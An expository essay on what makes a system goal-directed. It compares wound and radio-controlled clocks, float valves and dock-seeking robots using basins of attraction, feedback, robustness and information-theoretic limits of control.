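# Clocks, goal-seeking robots and robustness: when does a system have a goal?

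## What the contrast is and the terms it needs

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour aims at an outcome. People ascribe goals to one another and to animals, engineers ascribe them to some machines, and some biologists ascribe them to growing embryos. Philosophers have long asked what a system must do or be to count as goal-directed, and the question is also open in engineering and biology. One answer is that a system has an outcome as its goal if it reaches that outcome robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite interference.

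A wound clock shows the right time all day, but only if somebody set it correctly in the morning. If they set it ten minutes slow, it stays ten minutes slow. A robot with a camera and a program for finding its charging dock reaches the dock from the hallway, from the far side of the table, or after someone has put it down facing the wrong way. Both machines are reliable, and their parts obey the same physics. Yet an observer is inclined to say that only the robot is trying to get somewhere, and it is not obvious what in the two machines justifies the difference.

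### Filling a bath

To illustrate the terms, suppose somebody wants 100 litres of water in a bath, give or take two, and the tap delivers 10 litres a minute. The *configuration* (or state) is a full description of the system and its surroundings at one moment: how much water the bath holds, whether the plug is in, how far the tap is open and the pressure in the pipe. An *initial condition* is the configuration at the start of a run, such as an empty bath with the plug in. The *target set* contains the configurations that count as reaching the outcome, here those with between 98 and 102 litres in the bath. *Discrete planning*, a textbook chapter on planning for robots, defines its basic problem using the same pieces: a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state follows each action, one initial state and a set of goal states. A solution is a finite sequence of actions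 that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

In engineering, *open-loop* action follows a fixed sequence that takes no account of the current situation. An example is opening a bath tap and letting a timer close it after ten minutes. The timer adds 100 litres regardless of what is already in the bath, so an empty bath ends at 100 litres and a bath with 30 litres in it ends at 130. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all initial conditions from which the system ends in the target set. For the timer, with the plug in and the pressure normal, the basin includes only starting volumes from 0 to 2 litres.

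If a float valve replaces the timer, the tap closes once the water has lifted a float to the 100-litre mark. The basin grows to include every starting volume between 0 and 102 litres. The valve is *closed-loop*, or works by feedback, because it acts on a signal about the current situation, in this case the water level. The valve cannot remove water, so a start at 130 litres is still outside the basin. So is any start with the plug out and the bath draining faster than the tap can fill it.

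A *perturbation* is a change that something makes to the system or its surroundings during a run. Somebody scoops out 20 litres after five minutes, say, or the water pressure halves at the same moment. To see what perturbations add, it helps to have a third arrangement, in which a person looks at the water level once, works out how many minutes the tap needs, sets the timer accordingly and leaves the room. The final volumes, in litres, are these:

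| | Starts empty | Starts at 30 litres | Starts empty, loses 20 litres midway | Starts empty, pressure halves midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, always ten minutes | 100 | 130 | 80 | 75 |
| Timer, after one look | 100 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| Float valve | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The single look is enough to cope with varied starts. It is no help against anything that happens afterwards.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes this kind of convergence as a loss of information. With the ten-minute timer, one can recover the starting volume by subtracting 100 from the final volume. With the valve, every starting volume below the mark ends at the same level, so one cannot recover the starting volume from the final one. Samengo holds that an observer can ascribe a goal wherever a broad set of initial states ends up in a small set of final states. She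 concludes that one successful trip does not show that a car drives itself, and that the observer has to see it arrive from arbitrary starting places and through varying traffic.

She adds that the laws of physics are reversible at bottom, so the information about how the system started must still exist somewhere. She illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that lets gas molecules pass from the right-hand chamber of a box into the left but never back. The gas ends up on the left however it was first arranged, and an observer who looks only at the gas could describe it as wanting to shrink. But the demon's memory has recorded where each molecule came from, so an observer who counts the demon as part of the system finds that no information has been lost. A *goal attribution*, meaning an observer's claim that a system is directed at a certain outcome, therefore depends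 on what the observer has already decided to include in the system.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

A machine can be called mechanical in two senses, and only the second separates the clock from the robot. In the first sense, a machine is mechanical if it works through the arrangement and interaction of its parts, which is true of the clock, the robot and the float valve. In the second, a process is mechanical if it runs without regard to an outcome. The clock's gears turn at the same rate whether the hands are right or wrong, but the direction in which the robot's motors turn depends on where the dock is.

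Confusing the senses of "goal" makes goals look mysterious. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes a mechanistic world view in which causes lie in the past and goals lie in the future, so explaining something by its goal seems to require a future state to influence the present. But the robot responds to a signal about its current distance from the dock, and the future docking plays no causal part. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) also denies that goal-directedness requires backward causation, a vital force or conscious intention.

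One can also draw the line by asking which explanation is simpler. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey written for researchers on AI risk, takes an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a footballer kicks the winning shot. Newton's laws and the force of the kick explain the ball's path most simply. Although the player's legs are made of atoms, her movements are far easier to explain by her aim of scoring than by what those atoms do.

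### The torpedo and the clock

The attempt to define purpose without mysterious causes owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a current state and an intended one. Engineers had been building devices that did this since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. According to Pickering, the new step was to apply one analysis to machines, animals and people. This became the basis of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

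Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object from the outside, considering the changes it produces in its surroundings and the external events that modify it, and leaving aside its internal construction. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and classify it by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise purposeless, or random. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event.

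Four machines illustrate the distinction. A roulette wheel's designer meant it to be purposeless. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works, since one can also fire it at random. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but Rosenblueth and colleagues say its movement is not purposeful, because it has no specific final condition to reach. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is their example of a machine with its own purpose.

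The definition of a goal does not clearly support excluding the clock. Until the spring runs down, the hands of an accurate clock stand in a definite correlation, in time, with another event, the turning of the earth. Perhaps the word "final" disqualifies the clock, but it would then raise the same problem for a machine that follows a moving light without ever catching it. If the clock lacks something else, the definition does not mention it.

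The next division, between purposeful behaviour with feedback, which they call teleological, and purposeful behaviour without it, offers a better candidate for the missing ingredient. In a broad sense, feedback occurs whenever some of a machine's output returns as input, as in certain amplifiers, where the returning signal adds to the original and corrects nothing. They use the word in the narrower sense of negative feedback, in which the remaining error, measured against a goal, controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise overshoot.

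They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to leave the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback empty. The class can still have members because the signal from the goal that must guide the behaviour may come before the movement begins. A snake striking at a frog moves so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from its retina to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the strike. It is probably guided only by what it saw before it struck, like the person who looks at the bath once and then leaves the room.

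Continuous feedback does not guarantee that a machine will reach its goal either. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and badly overshoots when the light turns. The error on the other side is now larger, so the correction is stronger and the machine swings back further. The swings keep growing until the machine misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, they shake more and more as the glass nears their mouth, and spill the water. A closed loop can therefore have a very small basin of attraction if its corrections are too strong or come too late.

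The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A teleological system in their sense may be as deterministic as a clock, and it contrasts with behaviour that no error signal controls. They concede that their definition of purpose is vague, and philosophers later attacked it, partly because one can search for a thing that does not exist.

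### James's test

A way of testing for a fixed end was already half a century old. William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, completed in 1890, compares iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never pass round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing stands in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James makes the same comparison under water. Air bubbles rising in a pail lodge beneath an inverted jar and stay there, although a short descent to the rim would free them, whereas a frog in need of air explores until it finds the way down and out. James describes the living cases as "the fixed end, the varying means".

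The test is to change the conditions and see what else changes. The filings end up with a different result, while Romeo changes his behaviour and reaches the same result. The physiologists James discusses had applied this test in the laboratory to systems very unlike Romeo, such as headless frogs. If an experimenter irritates the right knee of a headless frog with acid, the right foot wipes the acid away. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have kept moving the right stump uselessly through the air, and concluded that the movement had a purpose. James cites them to show which test they were relying on, without saying whether they were right.

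James also reports an argument by the German writer Otto Liebmann that uses a clock in place of the filings. A clock that runs too fast does not notice its error and try to correct it, and it obeys the laws of mechanics as faithfully as the best chronometer does. A man who says that twice four is two, by contrast, is at once conscious of a mistake. Liebmann concluded that mechanism could not account for mental action. James's own use of the test is nearly as ambitious, since he takes the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, to be the mark of mind. The 1943 essay sets a much weaker requirement. Its torpedo corrects errors, and we need not assume that it is conscious of them.

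### The robustness criterion

The *robustness criterion* keeps James's procedure but drops his conclusion about minds. Under this criterion, a system has an outcome as its goal if three conditions hold. First, the target set is small compared with the range of configurations the system could end up in. Second, the basin of attraction is wide, meaning that the system reaches the target set from a great many initial conditions. Third, the system still reaches the target set when perturbations occur during the run.

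Without the first condition, a bath could have the goal of containing some amount of water or other. The second excludes the ten-minute timer, which succeeds only from a nearly empty bath. The third excludes the timer that somebody sets after one look. Strictly, the third condition follows from the second if the system is described fully enough, because a perturbation just moves the system to a new configuration, which either lies in the basin or doesn't. For the one-look timer, the full configuration includes the minutes left to run as well as the litres in the bath, and scooping out water creates a mismatch between the two. An experimenter who varies only the starting level will never see such a mismatch, which is a good reason to test for perturbations separately.

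Researchers have used other names for much the same marks. Heylighen lists *equifinality* (different initial states lead to the same final state), plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback. He explains them all by treating a goal as an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends to move, and adds that the system must be far from equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns can move and hold their shape, uses Heylighen's formulation that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin of attraction. This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, so the float valve would be more goal-directed than either timer, and less so than a bather who finds the plug out and puts it back in.

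## A wound clock and a clock set by radio

A pendulum clock is more robust than the contrast with the robot suggests, because the pendulum soon returns to its usual swing if somebody jogs it. But if somebody moves the hands, the clock doesn't correct the reading, which is what people want a clock for.

### From the weight to the hands

A longcase clock, the tall household kind, gets its power from a weight on a string wound round a spindle. As the weight sinks, it turns the spindle, which drives the escape wheel through a gear train (a series of toothed wheels). If nothing stopped it, the escape wheel would spin until the weight reached the floor. The anchor, a curved piece with a tooth at each end, prevents this by rocking with the pendulum. When the pendulum swings, one tooth of the anchor releases the escape wheel, which begins to turn, but the other tooth catches it almost at once. The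 anchor and escape wheel together make up the escapement.

Denny (2002), in *The pendulum clock*, describes a pendulum about a metre long, which takes two seconds to swing there and back. The anchor releases the escape wheel twice in that time, so a hand attached to the wheel advances a sixtieth of a circle every second, with a tick. Slower wheels turn the minute and hour hands. As the escape wheel turns, it pushes the anchor slightly, which replaces the energy the pendulum loses to friction. In some clocks, a coiled spring drives the wheels instead of a weight.

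The hands are in effect a counter, showing the time somebody last set them to plus the number of swings the pendulum has made since.

### Why the swing recovers and the reading does not

Suppose the pendulum passes its lowest point at speed x. Over the next full swing, friction leaves it a fraction r of that speed and the escapement adds a fixed amount p, so its speed becomes rx + p. The speed stops changing when x = p/(1 − r). If the pendulum is moving faster than that, it loses more speed to friction than the escapement restores, so it slows down; if it is moving slower, it speeds up. Each full swing multiplies any difference from the steady speed by r. Denny's rough figures for a clock that runs for a week on one winding give an r of about 0.98, so a disturbance halves every 37 swings, or in a little over a minute.

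Two equations describe the clock over longer stretches of time:

dA/dt = −k(A − A₀)

dφ/dt = ω

Here A is the size of the swing, A₀ is its steady size and k is the rate at which it recovers. The phase, φ, is how far the pendulum has moved through its cycle, counting all completed cycles, and ω is the rate at which the phase advances. Milburn (2020), in *The thermodynamics of clocks*, derives the equation for the swing from the forces on the pendulum, with k equal to half the friction coefficient and A₀ proportional to the strength of the escapement's push divided by the friction. In Milburn's equation for the phase, the pushes make ω slightly different from the rate of a free pendulum, but no term pulls φ towards any particular value.

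The solutions show the difference:

A(t) = A₀ + (A(0) − A₀)e^(−kt)

φ(t) = φ(0) + ωt

The starting swing, A(0), appears only in a term that shrinks towards zero, so the size of the swing eventually stops depending on how it began. The starting phase, φ(0), stays in the sum and never shrinks. The clock's hands display the phase, which Hoyng (2015), in *Dynamics and performance of clock pendulums*, treats as the time measured by the pendulum, as opposed to the time on a stable reference clock in the laboratory.

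Physicists call such a phase *neutrally stable*, meaning that a small displacement neither grows nor fades. Lahiri and Gupta (2026), in *Quantum synchronization*, point out that when a system's equations don't explicitly depend on time, any solution shifted earlier or later is also a solution. An accurate clock set five minutes slow is therefore doing exactly what a correctly set clock did five minutes ago. Its mechanism is working normally, so it does nothing to correct the error.

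The clock recovers its usual swing only if the pendulum is already moving enough. *Huygens synchronisation of three clocks equidistant from each other* (D'Aniello and Oliveira, 2019) models friction as a constant force, and in that model every start above a minimum speed leads to the same swing. In Hoyng's model, the clock stalls if the swing is too narrow to work the escapement, so somebody who winds a stopped clock must also push the pendulum to start it.

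If the outcome is a swing of three degrees to either side, the pendulum clock meets all three conditions of the robustness criterion. The target set is small, the basin of attraction is wide, and the swing recovers from knocks. The criterion therefore implies that the clock has the goal of swinging three degrees, although no part of it measures the swing or compares it with anything. If the outcome is showing the correct time, the same clock fails the criterion, because it stays wrong after someone moves the hands.

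### How errors build up

A twelve-hour dial has 43,200 settings one second apart, and only one of them is right at any moment. If somebody sets a clock five minutes behind, it starts 150 full swings behind. If it then runs at exactly the right rate, it will still be five minutes behind a year later.

Real clocks also run a little fast or slow. Denny reports that the early clocks of Christiaan Huygens, who designed the first pendulum clock for which there is certain evidence, were accurate on land to within a minute a day, and that later models improved this to 10 seconds. An error of 10 seconds a day is only one part in 8,640, but a clock that loses that much is five minutes slow after 30 days. After nearly twelve years it has lost twelve hours and briefly shows the right time again, as a stopped clock does twice a day. Neither clock reaches the right reading in the sense that matters here,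 because neither stays there.

The width of a pendulum's swing affects the clock's rate, so the swing and the reading are not quite as separate as they are in the two simple equations. A wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one, which slows the clock, while the escapement's pushes speed it up by a smaller amount. Hoyng calculates a loss of about 10 seconds a day for a pendulum that swings about three and a half degrees to either side. If a knock widens that swing by a tenth, Hoyng's equations give a two-second pendulum a loss of a little under a fifth of a second while the swing recovers. The clock never regains that time, even after the swing has returned to its old size.

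Random disturbances also affect the amplitude and phase differently. Milburn adds noise to the equations to represent the tiny irregular jolts that always accompany friction. The restoring term keeps the swing close to A₀, but jolts to the phase accumulate because nothing removes them. In an ordinary pendulum clock at room temperature, the jolts are far too small to notice.

### Setting the clock from outside

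A radio-controlled clock receives a broadcast of the correct time and adjusts its reading to match. Suppose one such clock picks up the signal every night and runs on its own oscillator in between, gaining or losing a little as other clocks do. After 30 days, and just after the night's signal, it compares with two wound clocks as follows:

| Reading at the start | Wound clock, exact rate | Wound clock, loses 10 seconds a day | Radio-controlled clock |
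|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 minutes slow | Right |
| 5 minutes slow | 5 minutes slow | 10 minutes slow | Right |
| 5 minutes fast | 5 minutes fast | Right | Right |

If someone sets the exact wound clock and the radio clock correctly and watches them for a month, the dials will agree except for the radio clock's slight drift between signals. If the radio clock's own oscillator is also exact, they will agree to the second. No recording of the dials from that month could show which clock would correct an error, because neither had an error to correct. Opening the cases would show that only one clock has a receiver, but the robustness criterion concerns behaviour. An observer relying on behaviour has to move the hands and wait for the next signal to see which clock corrects itself.

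Testing a clock from only one wrong starting time may not be enough. A clock that starts five minutes fast and loses 10 seconds a day is exactly right on the thirtieth day, so someone who looked only then would think it had corrected itself. Starting it with a different error, or checking again a week later, would show that it had not. The observer also has to vary the time the clock shows. Trying a hundred different starting swings would not distinguish the clocks, because a wound clock recovers from those.

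To reach the right reading from any setting, the radio clock needs information from outside its mechanism, which it gets from the signal. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so picking out one setting from 43,200 takes log₂ 43,200, or about 15.4 bits. The wound clock needs the same 15.4 bits, but it gets them once, from the person who sets it, and then keeps time by counting swings. If the radio clock's reading is already known to be within 10 seconds of the right time, only 21 settings are possible, and about 4.4 bits are enough.

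A steady beat from outside would not supply enough information, although it would have some effect. Because nothing holds the phase in place, a weak rhythmic push can capture it. *Quantum Synchronization* (2026), a review of how oscillators fall into step, identifies neutral stability as the reason they can do so. Lahiri and Gupta describe the capture with an equation for D, the difference in phase between an oscillator and the outside beat:

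dD/dt = Δω − ε sin D

Here Δω is the difference between the oscillator's natural rate and the rate of the beat, and ε is the strength of the push. If |Δω| ≤ ε, D settles at a constant value, and from then on the oscillator runs at exactly the rate of the beat.

A push like this could correct a clock that loses 10 seconds a day, but not one that is five minutes slow, because sin D is the same after any whole number of cycles. A pendulum with a two-second cycle would fall into step with the beat while 150 cycles behind, and would stay that far behind. For such a pendulum, the beat supplies only one of the 15.4 bits, enough to tell one second from the next. The rest have to come from a coded message that gives the hour, minute and second.

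In 1665 Huygens noticed that two clocks hanging from the same beam had synchronised, with their pendulums swinging in opposite directions. D'Aniello and Oliveira analyse three identical clocks on one wall, where the kick each escapement gives its own pendulum also slightly jolts the other two clocks. The pendulums end up a third of a cycle apart. Clocks coupled like this regulate one another's rhythm, but they may all still show the wrong time.

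### Buffering and correction

Makers of pendulum clocks had no signal to correct the reading, so they tried to prevent errors. Heat was one of the main causes. A steel pendulum lengthens as it warms and swings more slowly, and Denny gives the loss as one second a day for a rise of about 2 °C. A clock in a room that is 20 °C warmer in summer than in winter would therefore run 10 seconds a day slower in summer. In 1721 the London clockmaker George Graham introduced a pendulum with a jar of mercury in place of the usual metal weight. Warmth lengthens the rod and lowers the jar, but it also makes the mercury in the jar expand upwards. With the right amount of mercury, the two effects cancel and the rate hardly changes.

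Graham's pendulum is an example of *buffering*, in which a built-in arrangement cancels the effect of a disturbance the designer foresaw. The mercury responds to temperature, one cause of error, but nothing in the clock responds to the error itself. If the rod was too long from the start, the clock runs slow at every temperature and the mercury does not correct it. Nor does the mercury correct for thickening oil or a child moving the hands.

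*Correction* works by negative feedback, so it responds to the error itself. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, the first documented example is a water clock built in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria. The clock measured time by a steady flow of water out of a vessel. Water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one, so he needed to keep the water level constant.

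His solution was much like the float valve on the bath. Most toilet tanks also have one. Pressing the flush lever lightly releases only some of the water, and the tank refills to the same line as after a full flush. It would do the same after a leak, because the valve responds only to the water level. Moving the float on the rod that links it to the valve changes the level at which the valve closes.

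Passing a robustness test is weak evidence that a system corrects errors if the test includes only disturbances the maker anticipated. An observer who tested clocks only by heating the room might conclude that Graham's pendulum was as robust as a device that corrects errors. To see the difference, the observer would have to introduce a disturbance that Graham had not prepared for.

The water clock also shows that a machine may correct one quantity but not another. Its float valve restores the level in the supply vessel, which keeps the flow steady, but the time shown depends on how much water has run into the clock since somebody started it. If that person started it an hour late, the clock stays an hour slow. A radio-controlled clock corrects the reading itself.

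### Does the radio clock have a goal?

Under the robustness criterion, a clock set by radio has a goal, at least while the signal reaches it. Its target set is one of the 43,200 settings on the dial, and its basin of attraction includes all of them. If somebody moves the hands, the clock returns to the right reading. Its reading after a signal doesn't depend on where the hands started, just as the final water level with the float valve doesn't depend on the starting level.

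The radio clock also fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal, since after each signal its reading has a definite correlation with the transmitter's clock. It may even have feedback in their narrower sense. If a radio clock turns its hands forward by five minutes because they are five minutes slow, the error controls how far the hands move.

But a machine can get from any starting point to the right reading without using an error. Suppose a television channel shows a clock face between programmes. A television tuned to that channel then shows the right time whatever was on the screen before, and if a viewer changes channel and changes back, the right time returns. Few people would say that the television has the goal of showing the right time. It copies what it receives. A radio clock with a digital display might also only copy, if it writes the received time over the old one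 without working out the difference between them.

A clock with hands cannot overwrite its reading as a digital clock does, because its hands have to move to the correct position, and how far they move depends on the error. But if both clocks start with the same error and receive the same signal, both end up showing the right time. Anyone who thinks that only the clock with hands has a goal must be relying on how it corrects the error, which the robustness criterion leaves out. If we accept the criterion as it stands, the digital clock has a goal too, and we then need a reason to say that the television doesn't.

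It is also unclear which goal the radio clock would have. If the transmitter broadcasts the wrong hour, the clock will show that hour and return to it whenever somebody corrects the hands. A critic can say that the clock's goal was only ever to match the signal. A defender can answer that a person who sets their watch by a faulty station clock can still want the right time. This comparison helps the defender less when there is other evidence of the time, because the person can notice that it is dark outside when their watch shows noon, while the clock has only the signal.

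For the same reason, the radio clock does poorly on James's test of a fixed end with varying means. If somebody shuts it in a steel cabinet that blocks the signal, it drifts like any other clock and does nothing to find another source of the time. James would probably not have said it had a purpose. If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, though, the cabinet shows only that the clock's basin of attraction is smaller than it looked, because the basin includes no configuration in which the signal is blocked.

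## A robot that reaches one place from many starting points

A radio clock only has to get the reading on its dial right, but a robot looking for its charging dock also has to cope with its surroundings, and the number of ways they can be arranged grows very fast.

### Counting the layouts

Suppose a building has ten rooms with 20 doors between them, and each door is either open or shut. Each door adds only one item to a description of the building but doubles the number of possible layouts, so the number of layouts grows exponentially. Twenty doors have 2^20 = 1,048,576 layouts. If the dock is in one room and the robot can start in any of the other nine, there are 9,437,184 initial conditions.

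A robot might follow a fixed list of moves that leads from one room through six doors to the dock. It arrives if all six doors are open, whether the other 14 are open or shut, so the list works in 2^14 = 16,384 layouts, or one in 64. A list for a route through three doors would work in one layout in eight. Either list fails if any door on its route is shut, and will usually fail if the robot starts in the wrong room.

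Another robot has a sensor that shows which doors of its current room are open and which rooms lie beyond them, and it keeps a record of the rooms it has visited. Its program needs only two rules. If an open door leads to a room it hasn't visited, the robot goes through. Otherwise, it goes back to the room from which it first entered the current one. It makes at most nine moves into new rooms and eight moves back, so it reaches the dock within 17 moves if a path exists. If it ends up back where it started with nothing left to try, it has visited every room it could reach and the dock was not in any of them, so it fails only when there is no path.

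The robot's basin of attraction still doesn't include every layout. If the starting room and the dock's room have four doors each and none in common, at least one of the two rooms is completely shut off in 126,976 of the layouts, about 12 per cent, and no robot could get through. A perturbation can also make the robot fail. If somebody opens a door that the robot has already checked, it may give up even though there is now a route. One remedy is for the robot to clear its record and search again whenever it gets stuck. It will then reach the dock as long as people eventually leave the doors alone and a path remains.

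### A table or a search

A designer could also give the robot a table with one entry for every situation. The robot would sense the whole layout, look up its current room and the positions of all the doors, and go through whichever door the table listed. The table grows with the number of layouts, but the two search rules stay the same:

| Doors between the ten rooms | Layouts | Entries in the table | Most moves the search needs |
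|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,216 | 17 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,437,184 | 17 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 9,663,676,416 | 17 |

In the 1980s several researchers proposed something like this table for robots in unpredictable surroundings and called it a universal plan. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans were impractical. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. With n yes-or-no sensors, there are 2^n situations. If a plan specifies only whether to act in each situation, there are 2^(2^n) different plans.

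For most plans, the table can't be compressed into a small electronic circuit, because there are far fewer small circuits than plans. Ginsberg counted how many different circuits can be built from a given number of gates, the simple components that combine two yes-or-no signals into one. He concluded that the number of gates a typical plan needs grows roughly as 2^n, where n is the number of sensors. For a yes-or-no decision based on 20 sensors, his equation gives about 31,000 gates, and for 30 sensors about 20 million.

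The argument assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. It also concerns typical plans, and a useful plan may be far from typical. Ginsberg's example is a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" and could face more than 9! = 362,880 situations. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had written a compact plan for the task, but he assumed a sensor that detected how much of the word was already in place. Ginsberg objected that such a sensor does much of the planning itself.

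Ginsberg saw that his argument might seem to rule out planning altogether, because a computer that runs a planning program is also a collection of gates. He replied that people manage to work out what to do, so a machine might too if the world is regular enough. The ten rooms are regular in this way because a door always joins the same two rooms. The right move therefore isn't an arbitrary function of the 20 doors, and that is why two rules can replace nine million entries. Ginsberg also accepted that a robot could store its responses to all the reasonably likely situations in advance, and that approximate tables were suitable for walking or playing a video game.

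If the table is complete and correct, the robot that uses it reaches the dock from every starting point where the searching robot succeeds. Both robots are closed-loop, and the robustness criterion doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who thinks only the searching robot is really looking for the dock needs a reason that doesn't depend on how often it arrives.

### Where the starting point goes

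*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a configuration. If the possible configurations have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which equals log₂ N for N equally likely configurations. Suppose somebody puts the robot in one of the ten rooms at random, and every room has a path to the dock. The entropy of the robot's position is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, before the run and zero once it has reached the dock.

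The doors contribute another 20 bits if all layouts are equally likely, but the robot leaves the doors as it finds them, so their entropy doesn't change. A robot that copes with a million layouts therefore reduces entropy by no more than a robot that works in only one. The reduction measures how narrow the outcome is compared with the range of starting positions, not how many obstacles the robot can deal with.

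The searching robot's record of visited rooms corresponds to the memory in Samengo's example of Maxwell's demon. The record begins with the robot's starting room, so this information is lost only if the observer does not count the record as part of the system.

The robot must clear its record before its next run. As Samengo notes, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that storing information in a blank memory need not use any energy, but erasing it does. She gives the minimum as k_BT for each bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The usual figure, from the physicist Rolf Landauer, is k_BT ln 2, about 30 per cent less. At room temperature, erasing 3.3 bits takes at least about 10^−20 joules, far less than any motor uses. The erased information then survives only in slightly different movements of the surrounding molecules, which nobody can track.

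A system that keeps reaching its goal must therefore keep taking in something ordered, such as a charged battery or a blank memory, and giving off something disordered, such as heat. Samengo compares this to metabolism and extends the idea to machines. In her account, DNA replication works the same way. Adding a building block to the new strand changes the shape of nearby enzymes, and the cell has to restore them before they can add another.

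Samengo's condition for ascribing a goal would also cover a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. She accepts that observers could find goals almost anywhere, but thinks they do so only when the source of the order is hidden or too complicated to describe. If the demon compresses the gas only on weekdays, someone who says the gas wants to shrink will make wrong predictions at weekends, and will do better by mentioning the demon. Samengo's account explains why people talk about goals, but it also makes falling entropy a poor test of which systems have them.

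### What a controller needs to know

In 1956, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a limit on such systems, the *law of requisite variety*. If a controller's same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of available responses.

A circular corridor of 16 cells illustrates the law. The robot starts in any cell and makes one move, a fixed number of cells clockwise. If only one move is available, the 16 starts lead to 16 different ends. If the robot can choose between moving 0, 4, 8 and 12 cells, it can reach the same quarter of the circle from every start, but there are still four possible ends. It needs 16 available moves to reach the same cell from every start. It also has to choose the right move for its starting cell, and Ashby's count of responses doesn't measure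 how much the robot must know to do so.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a figure on that knowledge:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the initial configuration of the system and C is the controller's action. ΔH_closed is the amount by which a closed-loop controller reduces the system's entropy, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same set of actions. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between X and C, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit the controller gathers about X therefore lets it reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than the best open-loop controller could.

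Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a robot has to leave it off. The lamp has one button, which toggles it. Without a light sensor, pressing the button is no better than leaving it alone, and the entropy of the lamp's state stays at one bit. With a perfect sensor, the robot gains one bit of information, presses the button only when the lamp is on, and reduces the entropy to zero. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount. If the lamp has a separate "off" button instead, the robot can press it without knowing whether the lamp is on, so the open-loop term is one bit and no sensor is needed.

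The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, considers each action separately. Take all the runs in which a closed-loop controller chooses action c. In those runs it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always chose c would do, but from a narrower range of starts. Within that group, the entropy can therefore fall by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

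H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open

where X′ is the final configuration and the bar means "given the action". Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). The total reduction, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the definition of the mutual information, which completes the proof.

The proof compares the controller with open-loop controllers on narrower ranges of starts, so ΔH_open has to be the best result over every possible distribution of starts. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why with an example in which a wrong action makes the surroundings scatter at random. A blind controller facing uncertain starts would usually choose the wrong action and increase the entropy, so comparing a sighted controller with it would give a false bound. But when the start is known,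 a blind controller can choose the right action every time and at least avoid increasing the entropy.

The inequality gives the minimum amount of information a controller must have, but the controller may have much more. *Proof Explained* uses a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player enters a string. If the strings match, the output is 00000; if not, the output is the computer's string. A player who can see the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits. The best blind strategy reduces it by one bit, so the theorem implies that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, but they have four. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player always wins and the minimum rises to three bits.

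A controller may also waste its information. In the same game, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of information and never wins. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the inequality covers a single round of sensing and acting. A robot that checks the doors of every room it enters goes through many rounds. Touchette and Lloyd suggest a version for continuous control that counts only new information at each moment.

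### Ten steps to the left

A robot with no sensors is in a straight corridor of 11 cells with a wall at each end, and it is programmed to take ten steps to the left. If it starts at the right-hand end, it needs all ten steps to reach the left-hand wall. If it starts closer, it arrives early and spends the remaining steps pushing against the wall. It ends in the same cell from all 11 starts, so the entropy of its position falls from 3.5 bits to zero.

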